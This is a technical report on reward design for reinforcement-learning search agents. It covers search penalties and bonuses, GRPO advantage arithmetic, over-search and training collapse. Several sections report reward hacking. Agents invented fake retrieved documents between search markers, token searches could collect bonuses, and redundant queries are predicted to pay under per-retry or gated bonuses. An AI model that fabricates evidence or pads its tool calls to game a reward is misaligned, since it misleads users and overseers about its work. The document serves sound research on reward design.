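# Rewarding or penalizing the number of searches when training research agents

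## How search agents are trained by reinforcement learning

A search agent is a language model that answers questions with the help of a search engine. It writes a query, reads the passages that come back, and then either searches again or answers. Older retrieval systems fetch documents once and write one answer from them, whereas a search agent decides when to search, what to ask and when to stop (Lin, Wu and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search*, 2025). Early search agents learned to make these decisions from hand-written prompts or recorded examples. Many newer ones learn by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and an update to the model makes the high-scoring behavior more likely.

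The reward has to depend on whether the answer is right, but designers disagree about whether it should also depend on how many searches the agent ran. R1-Searcher, an early training recipe, adds a bonus for searching. Kimi-Researcher, a research agent from the company Moonshot AI, gives long attempts a smaller reward, and the OTC-PO method penalizes every tool call. Search-R1 is the simplest case because its reward does not depend on the number of searches.

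### One question, from prompt to answer

A trajectory is everything an agent does on one question, from the prompt to the final answer. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows one for a question about which city and state the singer behind the women's fragrance Curious comes from. This is a two-hop question because the agent needs the singer's name before it can look for a birthplace.

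The model begins by writing out what it needs to find, then writes a query about the fragrance between two markers that set a search request apart from ordinary text. When the closing marker appears, the training software pauses the model, runs the query against a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and pastes the top three passages into the model's context. These name Britney Spears. The next query asks for Spears's birthplace, and the passages give McComb, Mississippi. The agent now has its answer, but it runs a third search on the location of McComb before answering correctly. Jin and colleagues call this last search self-verification. It changed nothing in the answer. (A comparison model, trained the same way but without a search engine, guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.)

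A turn is one round of thinking and then acting. The perfume trajectory has four turns, three that search and one that answers. It has three search calls, meaning requests to the search tool, and each call carried one query. In other trajectories, the numbers of searching turns, calls and queries can differ. Search-R1 limits a trajectory to four actions, and in the published algorithm the final answer counts as one of them, so the perfume trajectory used all four. A malformed action also counts, and after one the software inserts a line prompting the model to rethink.

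Some other systems, such as ParallelSearch and RAG-R1, train the agent to send several queries in one turn. Another question in the Search-R1 paper asks whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older. An agent could search for both birth dates at once, which makes two queries, one turn, and either one or two calls, depending on the tool. For the perfume question, the agent cannot write the second query until it has read the result of the first. A penalty on each turn therefore increases with every sequential query but not with extra queries sent in the same turn, while a penalty on each query increases equally in both cases.

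### A reward for the answer alone

Search-R1 rewards only correctness. A trajectory earns 1 if its final answer exactly matches the reference string and 0 otherwise. The reward has no term for formatting or the number of searches, so the perfume trajectory earns 1 and would also have earned 1 with two searches. Exact matching takes little compute and is unambiguous, but it is strict enough to reject correct answers. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the model answered "Weezer", the name on the record, and earned 0 because the reference answer was "The Blue Album".

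Policy-gradient methods turn these scores into changes to the model. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, samples a trajectory and adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to

advantage × gradient of the log-probability of the text the model wrote,

where the advantage is the reward minus some baseline, roughly what the model could expect to earn on that question. A positive advantage makes the whole trajectory more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. PPO takes its baseline from a second network, the critic, which learns to predict the reward, and it also clips each update so that the model cannot change too much at once. GRPO does without a critic. It samples a group of trajectories for the same question and scores each against the others:

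advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Jin and colleagues used PPO by default and also tried GRPO with groups of five. GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed in long runs. Under both methods they left the retrieved passages out of the update, since the model had not written them. Without this exclusion, the average score of their 7-billion-parameter base model on seven question sets dropped from 0.431 to 0.343.

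GRPO gives the whole trajectory a single advantage. If the perfume trajectory beats its group's average, the update makes the needless third query more likely, along with the two useful ones. PPO's critic can in principle separate the needless query from the useful ones, because it predicts the reward at each point in the text. After the second search, a good critic would already predict a reward near 1, so the third query would get an advantage near zero, which would not train the model to drop it.

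### When another search pays

In this invented example of the trade-off, an agent's chance of a right answer on some set of questions rises with the number of searches as follows:

| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Gain from the latest search | Expected reward at a price of 0.02 per search | Expected reward at a price of 0.05 per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
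| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.56 | **0.50** |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.04 | **0.58** | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.45 |

Write p(n) for the chance of a right answer after n searches and c for the price of a search. An agent that runs n searches expects to earn p(n) − c × n. One more search changes that amount by p(n+1) − p(n) − c, so it pays exactly when

p(n+1) − p(n) > c.

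Under this break-even rule, the agent should stop after three searches if the penalty per search is 0.02, and after two if it is 0.05. Between 0.10 and 0.20, only the first search is worth running, and above 0.20 none is. A correctness-only reward has no search penalty. Because every search in the table raises the chance of a right answer, the best policy under that reward is to run all four, even though the last adds only one percentage point.

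The penalty per search determines how many searches count as much as one right answer. A penalty of 0.02 treats fifty searches as equal to one right answer. Document review also needs a common scale for effort and results. In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), reading a document costs £5 of an analyst's time and a relevant one saves £200. On those figures, the next document is worth reading if its chance of being relevant is above 2.5%.

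Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Are Not Decisions*, prove a version of the rule for tools with different costs, in which the agent divides each gain by the tool's cost before comparing it with the price. They place it in a line of work on costly search that includes Martin Weitzman's 1979 economic model. They also show that looking one step ahead is not always enough. The rule works in the table because each gain is smaller than the one before, but two-hop questions can break that pattern. If the model does not know where Spears was born, learning the singer's name barely helps by itself. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 0.30, 0.32 and 0.60 after zero, one and two searches, and the price is 0.10 per search. The first search gains only 0.02, so an agent that looks one step ahead answers immediately and expects 0.30. Running both searches would earn 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40.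 The agent therefore has to compare stopping now with the best of all the later stopping points.

Real measurements look a bit like the flat end of the table. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) ran an agent repeatedly from the same saved state, sometimes making it answer immediately and sometimes letting it run up to three more searches. On 400 multi-hop questions, allowing more searches raised the success rate from 69.38% to 73.56% and average token use from 1,069 to 6,829. At their main penalty of 0.005 per thousand tokens, the extra tokens subtract 2.9 points, less than the 4.2-point gain in success, so allowing more searches is worthwhile on average. Doubling the penalty would make it larger than the gain.

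On a larger set of 1,632 questions, the mean gain was 5.7 points, but the standard deviation across questions was 21.4 points, and the predictors that Ning and colleagues fitted to past runs explained less than 2% of the variance. A single penalty per search will therefore be wrong for many questions, and it is hard to tell in advance which ones. More retrieved text does not always help either. When Jin and colleagues had each search return five passages instead of three, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.400, which they attributed to irrelevant passages. The table assumes that an extra search never does harm.

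### Why a small count term can have a large effect

A correctness-only reward favors the fourth search in the table only slightly, because that search raises accuracy by one percentage point. Each trajectory earns either 1 or 0, so random variation between trajectories is much larger than this difference. Detecting it at two standard errors would take about 18,000 trajectories with three searches and another 18,000 with four.

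A reward term for the number of searches has no such noise, because the software counts them exactly. GRPO can then make the term's effect much larger than its designer intended. For example, suppose four trajectories on one question are all correct and use zero, one, two and three searches, with a penalty of 0.01 per search. They earn 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97. The mean is 0.985 and the standard deviation is about 0.0112, so the advantages are about +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the penalty is ten times larger, the rewards become 1.00, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. Their differences from the mean and their standard deviation both grow tenfold, so the advantages stay the same.

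For comparison, a group with two right and two wrong answers and no penalty gives advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty of 0.03 is therefore enough to make the update discourage a correct answer that took three searches more strongly than a wrong answer in an evenly split group.

*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives this cancellation for a related penalty, on text that a reasoning model writes after it has settled on an answer. When every response in a group is correct, the size of the penalty has almost no effect on the advantage. The cancellation is not exact because the formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. In groups that mix correct and incorrect responses, the size does affect the advantage. Suppose two trajectories are right and two wrong, and each pair has one trajectory with one search and one with three. At a penalty of 0.01 per search, the correct trajectory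 with one search gets an advantage of +1.02 and the correct one with three gets +0.98. At 0.10, they get +1.18 and +0.78. This probably explains why the coefficient still mattered in the paper's GRPO runs, where the smaller of two penalties gave better accuracy but reduced length less.

The severity of this problem depends on how often the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong. If the agent gets a question right 95% of the time, a group of four is all correct about 81% of the time, so the effect grows as the agent improves. In those groups, pushing the agent toward fewer searches is often reasonable, since a trajectory without any search also got the answer. All-wrong groups are more worrying. If the penalty also applies to wrong answers, the same arithmetic gives +1.34 to the trajectory that guessed without searching. Gating the penalty, or applying it only to correct answers,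 prevents this.

Some designers standardize correctness and efficiency separately and then add them. The search count can then outweigh correctness even when a group contains both right and wrong answers. If 15 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has a correctness advantage of only about +0.26, so an efficiency advantage of −1.34 with a weight of one quarter makes the total negative. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) call this advantage priority inversion and point out that a lower weight makes it rarer but doesn't rule it out.

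The cause is the division by the standard deviation, which does little damage when rewards are only 0 or 1. For groups of eight, *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the scaling then stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant, whereas fractional rewards have no comparably tight limit. The variant Dr. GRPO drops the division, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains. The four advantages in the example then become +0.015, +0.005, −0.005 and −0.015, and multiplying the penalty by ten multiplies them by ten, as a designer would expect. Chang and colleagues instead chose DAPO, which discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong. The size of the penalty coefficient therefore still matters, but training loses the easy questions, where needless searches seem most likely.

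### Over-search and premature stopping

An agent over-searches when it looks for information already in the model's parameters or keeps searching after it has enough evidence. It stops prematurely when it answers before gathering the evidence it needs. A correctness-only reward discourages premature stopping because a wrong answer earns no reward. It does not discourage over-searching because, according to *SAAS* (2026), it carries no signal about whether a search was necessary. A search penalty supplies that signal, but if the penalty is too high, guessing early has a higher expected reward than searching further.

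The same agent can search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it should. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Search Wisely*, examined two 7-billion-parameter agents step by step on four sets of multi-hop questions. For each search, they asked the model to answer that step's sub-question from memory and the preceding text. By this test, Search-R1 could have skipped 27.7% of its search steps and R1-Searcher 20.2%. They then checked the steps in which the agent had not searched, and found errors in 34% of Search-R1's and 63% of R1-Searcher's. These error rates surely overstate how often the agents should have searched but didn't, since some of the errors will be reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed. Still, the figures make it hard to conclude that either agent simply needs to search more, or less.

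Instructions in the prompt do not reliably solve the problem either. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a failing search tool and a stated budget of actions. When the budget was doubled, the agents answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made roughly twice as many tool calls, but did not succeed more often.

The number of searches alone gives little indication of whether an agent searched enough. In one of Search-R1's failures, the question asked what award the expanded version of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stoopid?" had been a finalist for. The agent searched three times in nearly the same words, got passages about the original article each time, and answered "National Magazine Award" instead of the Pulitzer Prize. It still needed a different query, perhaps one asking for the title of the book, whereas the perfume trajectory also had three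 searches but didn't need the third.

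## What happens to the number of searches when only the answer is rewarded

To show that a bonus or penalty changed how often an agent searches, a designer needs a control run, and the natural choice is one that rewards only correct answers. The number of searches rises in some of these runs and falls in others, and it also depends on settings that have no obvious connection to searching.

### Searching becomes a habit

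In a control run from the preliminary study in *SAAS*, an agent learned to search from a reward for the answer alone. The share of trajectories without any search fell to nearly zero by step 50. The share of searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence rose throughout training and approached 50%. Another experiment, on a 3-billion-parameter model, also rewarded only the answer in the first stage of training. Searches rose to about two per question while answer quality improved, so at least some of the extra searching was useful.

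The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain why trajectories without a search disappear. Suppose an agent gets a question right half the time if it searches and a quarter of the time if it doesn't, and a group contains four trajectories of each type. Three of the eight are right, and the average advantage is +0.26 for the trajectories that searched and −0.26 for those that did not. On a question the model always answers correctly without searching, all eight are right and every advantage is zero. Training on the first question makes searching more likely, and training on the second doesn't make it less likely, so the agent can start searching on questions that don't need it. *SAAS* does not test this explanation, but its data are consistent with it. The share of questions that the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, which should have made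 skipping the search more attractive.

The 7-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 also searched on most of the questions it could have answered from memory, 82.8% averaged over seven question sets. Only 18.9% of its searches were redundant, compared with 50% in the control run, but it averaged just 1.25 searches per question and so had few chances to search again. The redundant share was 37.8% on TriviaQA, where one fact is usually enough to answer the question, and 4.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the agent has to combine several.

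### Which wasted calls go with wrong answers

A needless search wastes time and money but may not harm the answer. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied waste and wrong answers together. They collected 221 trajectories from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks that require several tools. The agents could search the web, open pages, run Python code and read files. Another model then judged each call and marked it removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighboring call without breaking the chain of evidence.

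Of the 221 trajectories, 82.8% contained a removable call (the match with Search-R1's figure is a coincidence). Those trajectories averaged 5.7 removable calls each, and 68.0% of all calls in the sample were removable. Ye and colleagues sorted the waste into three forms, and one trajectory can contain more than one of them:

| Form of waste | What the agent does | Share of wasteful trajectories with this form | Share of those that end in a wrong answer |
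|---|---|---|---|
| No new information | Confirms a known fact again, wanders off the subject, or splits one request into several | 90.7% | 42.2% |
| Repeated call | Sends nearly the same request and gets nearly the same result | 63.4% | 68.1% |
| Evidence gap | Ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 41.5% | 73.7% |

The third search in the perfume trajectory, which confirmed McComb's location, belongs in the first row. One GAIA trajectory contained all three forms. The agent needed a World Bank table, and a link to it appeared in the results of six steps, but the agent never opened it. Only five of its calls advanced the task, and it reached the 20-call limit without answering. The 9-billion-parameter model reached the limit in 15.6% of its trajectories, and almost all of those failed.

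The error rates do not prove that repeating a call causes wrong answers, since a hard question could easily cause both. An evidence gap is more directly linked to failure because the agent never gets something it needs. The judge may also be wrong. In a later, larger set of trajectories, it marked 99.8% of the near-duplicate calls flagged by a mechanical test as removable, but that test can't check the judge's verdicts on needless verification.

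Ye and colleagues also did not test their diagnosis with a control run. They studied ordinary released models, whose full training recipe surely involved more than a correctness-only reward for searching. They point to the training objective because the proportion of wasteful trajectories was similar at both model sizes, 85.7% and 80.2%. That is suggestive, but the two models come from the same family and share much more than their objective.

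### What else changes the count

*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent in two stages. The first rewards the agent for searching. The second rewards the answer instead and deducts 2 for malformed output. The paper varies the answer metric, the training questions and the algorithm, which shows how much these choices matter when the second-stage reward does not include the number of searches.

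The answer metric made the largest difference to accuracy. Their default was the F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

If the reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi" and the agent answers "McComb", F1 is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. The exact-match reward for the same answer would be −1. The model trained with exact match averaged 39.7 across three sets of multi-hop questions, and the one trained with F1 averaged 60.6. A third model, rewarded for any answer containing the reference, averaged 59.5 but often produced long answers padded with irrelevant information. The exact-match model also wrote shorter responses during training.

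Strictness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On HotpotQA the exact-match model trailed the F1 model by only 3.4 points (62.0 against 65.4), but on 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 29.0 against 63.6. Search-R1 also trains on exact match and does not fail this badly, so the strict metric may have interacted with something else in the training recipe, which can't be identified from a single run per metric.

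Agents trained on harder questions searched more. Song and colleagues sorted training questions by how many attempts an untrained model needed to answer each one correctly. When they replaced the questions that took more than 20 attempts with ones that took 10 to 20, the agent searched less and its average score fell from 60.8 to 58.8. Training on a mix of HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA questions also produced more searches than training on either dataset alone. The score was 60.6 with the mix, 54.6 with HotpotQA alone and 43.6 with 2WikiMultiHopQA alone.

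The choice of algorithm changed the number of searches but barely changed the average score. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GRPO and Reinforce++, another method that needs no critic, earned similar rewards and averaged 59.0 and 58.9, but the GRPO agent searched more often and wrote more. GRPO scored higher on Bamboogle, a question set absent from training (56.0 against 50.4), and lower on HotpotQA (60.5 against 64.8). Comparing two reward designs can therefore mislead if they also use different algorithms or training questions.

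The number of searches also depends on the starting model. When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage with Llama, the agent stopped searching and answered from memory. An agent can learn to search from a correctness-only reward only if some of its early attempts include searches and those attempts do better than those without.

### When training shortens trajectories

An agent that already searches too much can learn to search less from the same kind of reward. In *KARL* (2026), the software company Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model, on two kinds of task. BrowseComp-Plus asks for one entity that satisfies several conditions, and the answer earns 1 or 0. TREC-Biogen asks for a report on a biomedical question, and the report earns between 0 and 1 depending on how many required facts it covers. The reward contains no term for the number of searches.

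The training objective also has a term that keeps the new model close to a reference model, which is either the original or the previous version:

expected reward − β × KL(new model, reference model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's behavior has moved from the old model's, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that change. The best policy under this objective multiplies each trajectory's old probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

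This formula can shorten trajectories even though it doesn't include their length. Suppose that half of an agent's trajectories on a question are short and right 60% of the time, while the other half are long and right 30% of the time. With β = 1, a right answer multiplies a trajectory's weight by about 2.72. The share of short trajectories then rises from 50% to 57% because more of them are right. Similarly, GLM 4.5 Air did worse on the questions where its trajectories were longest, and on BrowseComp-Plus it often reached the 200-step limit without settling on an answer.

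After one round of training, the median length of a BrowseComp-Plus trajectory fell from 50 steps to 20, while on TREC-Biogen it rose from 4 to 6. The direction of the change seems to depend on whether the agent starts with too many or too few searches for the task. However, these medians come from different training questions, because each version of the model helped write the questions for its own round.

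A comparison on fixed test questions avoids that problem. On 87 BrowseComp-Plus questions, the original model and the agents from both rounds of training found every required document in both of their attempts. The number of searches on these questions fell from 91 to 52 after the first round and to 32 after the second, while accuracy rose from 53% to 64% and then 71%. Most of the reduction was in searches made after the agent had found all the documents. On attempts that ended in a wrong answer, those late searches fell from 134.0 to 56.5. These questions are probably easier than average, since all three models found every document, but the results show that rewarding only correct answers can eliminate many unnecessary searches.

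Training did not remove all of the extra searching. In one trajectory, the trained agent identified the right answer at step 7 and then ran more than ten further searches. Some checked the remaining conditions in the question, and others only added confidence. In another case, GLM 4.5 Air tried to confirm all five conditions and ran out of steps. The trained agent could not confirm the last condition either, but it answered anyway, after 57 steps in one attempt and 7 in another. Some trajectories were still long after training. On one difficult question, the agent continued to step 155 and got the right answer, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up after 25 steps.

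Some of the short trajectories were failures. On one question that required arithmetic on sports statistics, the agent had already retrieved the numbers but kept searching for a page that gave the total, then stopped after 13 queries without an answer. The agent also gave up early more often after training. *KARL* suggests that the model may have learned a false association between short trajectories and correct answers. The example with β shows how this could happen. The update reinforces everything that short, successful trajectories have in common, including the decision to stop, so a correctness-only reward can make the agent more likely to give up even though giving up earns no reward.

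### A collapse that the search count does not reveal

Training with a correctness-only reward can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the number of searches. Jin and colleagues had seen GRPO's reward collapse in long runs of Search-R1. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, reproduced the collapse within 300 steps on four versions of Qwen2.5. They attributed it to lazy likelihood displacement, in which an update that should make correct trajectories more likely leaves their likelihood almost unchanged or even lowers it. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) had already described this effect in GRPO training in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*.

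For each action in a trajectory, such as writing a query or an answer, the definition compares the model before and after training:

Δ = ln(probability of the action after) − ln(probability of the action before).

Displacement occurs when the sum of Δ over a correct trajectory is at most a threshold ε that is small or non-positive.

One cause is that right and wrong trajectories often begin the same way. Two attempts at a question about the winner of Australia's 2015 rugby league final used nearly the same query and retrieved much the same passages. One answered "North Queensland Cowboys", which was correct, and the other "North Queensland", which failed the exact-match check. GRPO gives a whole trajectory one advantage, so the wrong answer also counted against a good query. By step 140 of one run, about 60% of wrong trajectories began with a search that returned the same documents as a correct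 trajectory's search.

The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero. If two of five trajectories are right, each right one has an advantage of +1.22 and each wrong one −0.82, so the totals are +2.45 and −2.45. When all five open with an identical query, the updates to that query cancel. The second cause, improbable text, makes the updates from wrong trajectories outweigh those from right ones, because wrong trajectories tend to contain more improbable words, and these produce larger updates. Retrieved passages add to the problem because the model is less certain of what to write after reading outside text.

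The process then reinforces itself, because lower likelihoods lead to more improbable text, which leads to larger harmful updates. In one run, the likelihood of correct trajectories was flat at first, declined slowly between steps 60 and 120, and then dropped sharply as the gradients exploded. The reward kept rising during the slow decline. Near the end, the model produced long strings of unrelated words, as in one attempt to name the main character of *Green Eggs and Ham*.

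Response length and the frequency of valid searches stayed nearly constant before the collapse, so tracking the number of searches would not have predicted it. Entropy, a measure of how random the model's next word is, rose sharply over the same period. This failure differs from call collapse, in which the number of searches drifts toward zero. Deng and colleagues recommend monitoring likelihood and entropy as well as reward.

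The proposed remedy, LLDS, adds a penalty to the training loss when an action in a trajectory with a zero or positive advantage becomes less likely. It prevented the collapse in all four Qwen2.5 models. On the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score over seven question sets rose from 0.350 for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse to 0.480 with LLDS.

Stable training did not always produce enough searching. The 3-billion-parameter base model stayed at one search per question with or without LLDS, even though its training data included multi-hop questions. A variant called LLDS-MA protects the words of the final answer less strongly, which weakens the habit of answering after the first search. With it, the model ran more than two searches per question, and its average score on multi-hop questions rose from 0.240 to 0.372. The reward still depended only on the answer, but the training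 loss in this run also depended on the search count, because the protection for answer words was proportional to the average number of valid searches and reached full strength at two.

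## Bonuses for searching, and the redundant queries they invite

A search bonus gives an agent a reason to search even when a reward for correctness alone would not lead it to start. Some designers give the bonus once per question. Others give it for every additional search, only after a right answer, or only on questions the agent could not have answered correctly without searching. The choice determines how much reward an agent can gain from unnecessary queries.

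### One payment per question

R1-Searcher uses a bonus only in the first of its two training stages. In that stage, a trajectory with n retrievals earns

reward = (0.5 if n ≥ 1, otherwise 0) + (0.5 if the format is correct, otherwise 0).

The answer has no effect on the first-stage reward, so a wrong answer after a search can earn the maximum of 1.0, while a right answer from memory earns at most 0.5. The second stage drops the bonus and rewards the F1 score, subtracting 2 if the format is wrong. Because F1 never exceeds 1, a malformed trajectory earns at most −1 even if its answer is perfect, while a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.

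Song and colleagues used 350 questions of medium difficulty in the first stage, 200 from HotpotQA and 150 from 2WikiMultiHopQA, and 8,148 questions in the second. With 16 trajectories per question and one pass through the data, the agent makes 5,600 attempts in the first stage, with the bonus, and about 130,000 in the second, without it.

R1-Searcher gives the same bonus for one search as for eight, the most it allows. An agent that searches once in the correct format already has the full reward, so a redundant second query adds nothing. The agent can still exploit the bonus by sending an arbitrary query and then answering from memory.

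Song and colleagues do not list token searches among the exploits they saw, but one of their examples shows what such a search might look like. Two models had to say when the last British king from the House of Hanover died. One, trained on recorded examples without reinforcement learning, decided from memory that the king was George III, searched for his date of death and answered 29 January 1820. The other, trained by reinforcement learning, searched for the last king first and then for the date of William IV's death, and correctly answered 20 June 1837. The first-stage reward would give both trajectories the same 0.5 for searching.

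R1-Searcher did not go on to search excessively, averaging 1.9 to 2.3 queries per question on four English question sets used in *Pangu DeepDiver* (Shi, Tan and colleagues, 2025). The first stage also kept the Llama model from skipping retrieval altogether. Song and colleagues report that problem only for Llama, and Search-R1 learned to search without a bonus, so not every model needs one.

Another exploit did appear in training. R1-Searcher's software normally runs each query and inserts the results between two document markers. Some models learned to write the markers themselves and invent the documents between them, without sending a query. Song and colleagues added a format rule forbidding documents without a retrieval, so a model that invents one loses a reward of 0.5 in the first stage and receives a penalty of 2 in the second.

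This looks more like answering from memory in the format of a search than an attempt to collect the search bonus, since n counts only actual retrievals, not invented documents. The stricter format rules also addressed a problem unrelated to searching. Base models trained without a KL term sometimes wrote nonsense late in training.

### A payment for every retry

A flat bonus gives an agent no reason to continue when its first query fails. *ReZero* (Dao and Le, 2025) adds a reward for each search after the first, which the agent receives only if the trajectory ends with a complete answer, even if that answer is wrong. The agent therefore can't collect the reward by searching without ever answering, but it can still collect it by sending several useless queries and then guessing.

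The perfume trajectory would earn two retry bonuses, one for a necessary query about Britney Spears's birthplace and one for an unnecessary query about McComb's location. Search-R1's failed attempt at the question about the magazine article would also earn two, even though its three queries were nearly identical and its answer was wrong.

Dao and Le trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 309 passages about the Apollo 3 mission and tested it on another 32. Two runs rewarded correct answers, correct format and retrieval of the right passage, and one also had the retry reward. The training procedure randomly degraded some search results, so first queries failed more often and retries were more useful than with a reliable search tool.

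The run with the retry reward reached 46.88% accuracy at step 250, or 15 of the 32 test questions. The control run peaked at 25.00%, or 8 questions, at step 350. Accuracy then fell to 0% in both runs, by step 450 with the retry reward and by step 700 without it.

The peaks differ by seven questions, or about 1.9 standard errors if the two results are independent. Each peak is the best of several tests in a single run, which makes the comparison even less reliable. The collapse came sooner with the retry reward, but the control run also collapsed, so the reward was not the only cause. Dao and Le suggest overfitting, instability in GRPO or a poor balance between the rewards as possible causes.

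The two runs also don't show whether the agent learned to reformulate its queries or just to send more of them. The paper describes a further reward for varied queries, with a penalty for duplicates and near-duplicates, but neither run used it. Redundant queries are therefore only a predicted exploit of the retry reward, and the experiment gives no evidence of how often they occurred.

### What useless searches can earn

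The earlier invented example shows why the prediction is plausible. In it, an agent's chance of a correct answer rises from 0.30 with no searches to 0.65 after four searches. Suppose further searches leave that chance at 0.65, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.05 per search to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The table compares an ungated bonus, which the agent earns whether or not its answer is correct, with a gated bonus, which it earns only for a correct answer and which is capped at 0.50.

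| Searches | Chance of a right answer | Expected reward with an ungated bonus | Expected reward with a gated bonus, capped at 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.975 |
| 30 | 0.65 | 2.15 | 0.975 |

With the ungated bonus, each search after the fourth adds only 0.05, so the best policy is to search until the turn budget runs out. A wrong answer after 20 searches earns 1.00, the same as a right answer with no searches. Another search lowers the expected reward only if it reduces the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. ReZero's condition would barely change this column, since an agent can almost always end with some answer.

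Gating makes useless searches less profitable but does not make them unprofitable. If b is the bonus per search and p(n) the chance of a right answer after n searches, the expected reward below the cap is

p(n) × (1 + b × n).

If the chance of a right answer, p(n), stays at 0.65, each extra search up to the tenth adds 0.05 × 0.65 = 0.0325 to the expected reward, and later searches add nothing. The agent can even gain reward by becoming less accurate. Going from four searches to ten raises the expected reward as long as p(10) is above 0.78 / 1.5 = 0.52, so the agent would still gain from six distracting searches that lowered its chance of a right answer from 65% to 53%.

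### Paying only after a right answer

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LexiHorizon*, used a gated bonus with a much smaller payment per call. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for web searches in which the exact wording of a query can decide whether the evidence appears. A language model grades each answer 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and the accuracy reward is 0.9 times the grade. The bonus is

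bonus = min(0.005 × N, 0.15) × accuracy reward,

where N is the number of tool calls. These include reading web pages and PDF files and running Python code as well as searching. A fully correct answer earns 0.0045 more for each call up to the thirtieth, for a maximum bonus of 0.135. A wrong answer earns no bonus.

Because the bonus multiplies the accuracy reward, it can't make a worse answer earn more than a better one. An answer graded 0.75 earns 0.675 × 1.15 = 0.776 with 30 calls, still less than the 0.9 for a fully correct answer with none. Among answers with the same grade, however, more calls earn more until the cap. In the running example, if every call is a search, the expected reward rises from 0.597 after four calls to 0.673 after 30, although the last 26 are useless. Those 26 calls would raise the expected reward even if they lowered the chance of a right answer from 65% to 58%.

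The training algorithm, GSPO, standardizes rewards within a group as GRPO does, so even this small bonus can produce large advantages when all the answers are correct.

LexiHorizon also applies a repetition penalty of 0.05 for each repetition the software detects, up to 0.5. One detected repetition cancels the bonus from about 11 calls on a fully correct answer, so repeating the same text is a bad strategy. But a useless query in new words may go undetected and still earn the bonus.

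Nong and colleagues gated the bonus because they predicted that an unconditional one would encourage redundant searches. Their main comparisons varied how much context the agent had but kept the bonus the same, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either the bonus or the gate.

The comparisons show that agents trained with the same bonus can search very different amounts. One version of the agent kept every tool result in its context and averaged 29.5 tool calls per question at test time. Another kept all its reasoning and actions but only the five most recent tool results, and it averaged 54.9. The second version was also more accurate, scoring 59.8% against 49.6% on XBench and 38.5% against 31.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, two sets of difficult search questions.

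The bonus stops growing at 30 calls, so it does not directly explain an average near 55. The extra calls may have improved the answers, or the agent may have learned a habit that continued past the cap. The average of 29.5 is close to the cap, but this could easily be a coincidence, since some trajectories in that version ran to 67 calls or more.

In 55 trajectories, the agent dropped a tool result that contained evidence for the answer. Its written reasoning preserved the evidence in all 23 cases with 40 calls or fewer, but in only 21 of the 32 cases with more than 40. A bonus for effort can therefore lead an agent into longer trajectories, where it is more likely to forget what it has found, although LexiHorizon's cap limits the direct incentive.

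Gating also makes a bonus weakest when an agent rarely succeeds, because a trajectory without a correct answer earns nothing for its searches. With a context limit of 64,000 tokens instead of 128,000, many trajectories ran out of space before finishing. Tool use fell sharply during training, the reward dropped to near zero, and 66.97% of answers at test time were valid, compared with 99.88% with the larger limit. Both runs included the bonus, but it could do little to keep the agent searching under the smaller limit.

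### Paying only where searching made the difference

Shi and colleagues tried to identify the questions that required a search. Their agent, DeepDiver, makes 14 attempts at each question. If only attempts that searched are right, each right attempt earns an extra 1.0. This bonus is the same however many times the attempt searched, so a redundant second search earns nothing, as in R1-Searcher.

The four bonuses treat the report's earlier examples differently:

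| Bonus | Perfume question, right after two searches | Perfume question, right after three searches | Magazine question, wrong after three near-identical searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher, first stage | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReZero | One retry payment | Two retry payments | Two retry payments |
| LexiHorizon | 0.009 | 0.0135 | 0 |
| DeepDiver | 1.0 if no attempt without a search is right | 1.0 if no attempt without a search is right | 0 |

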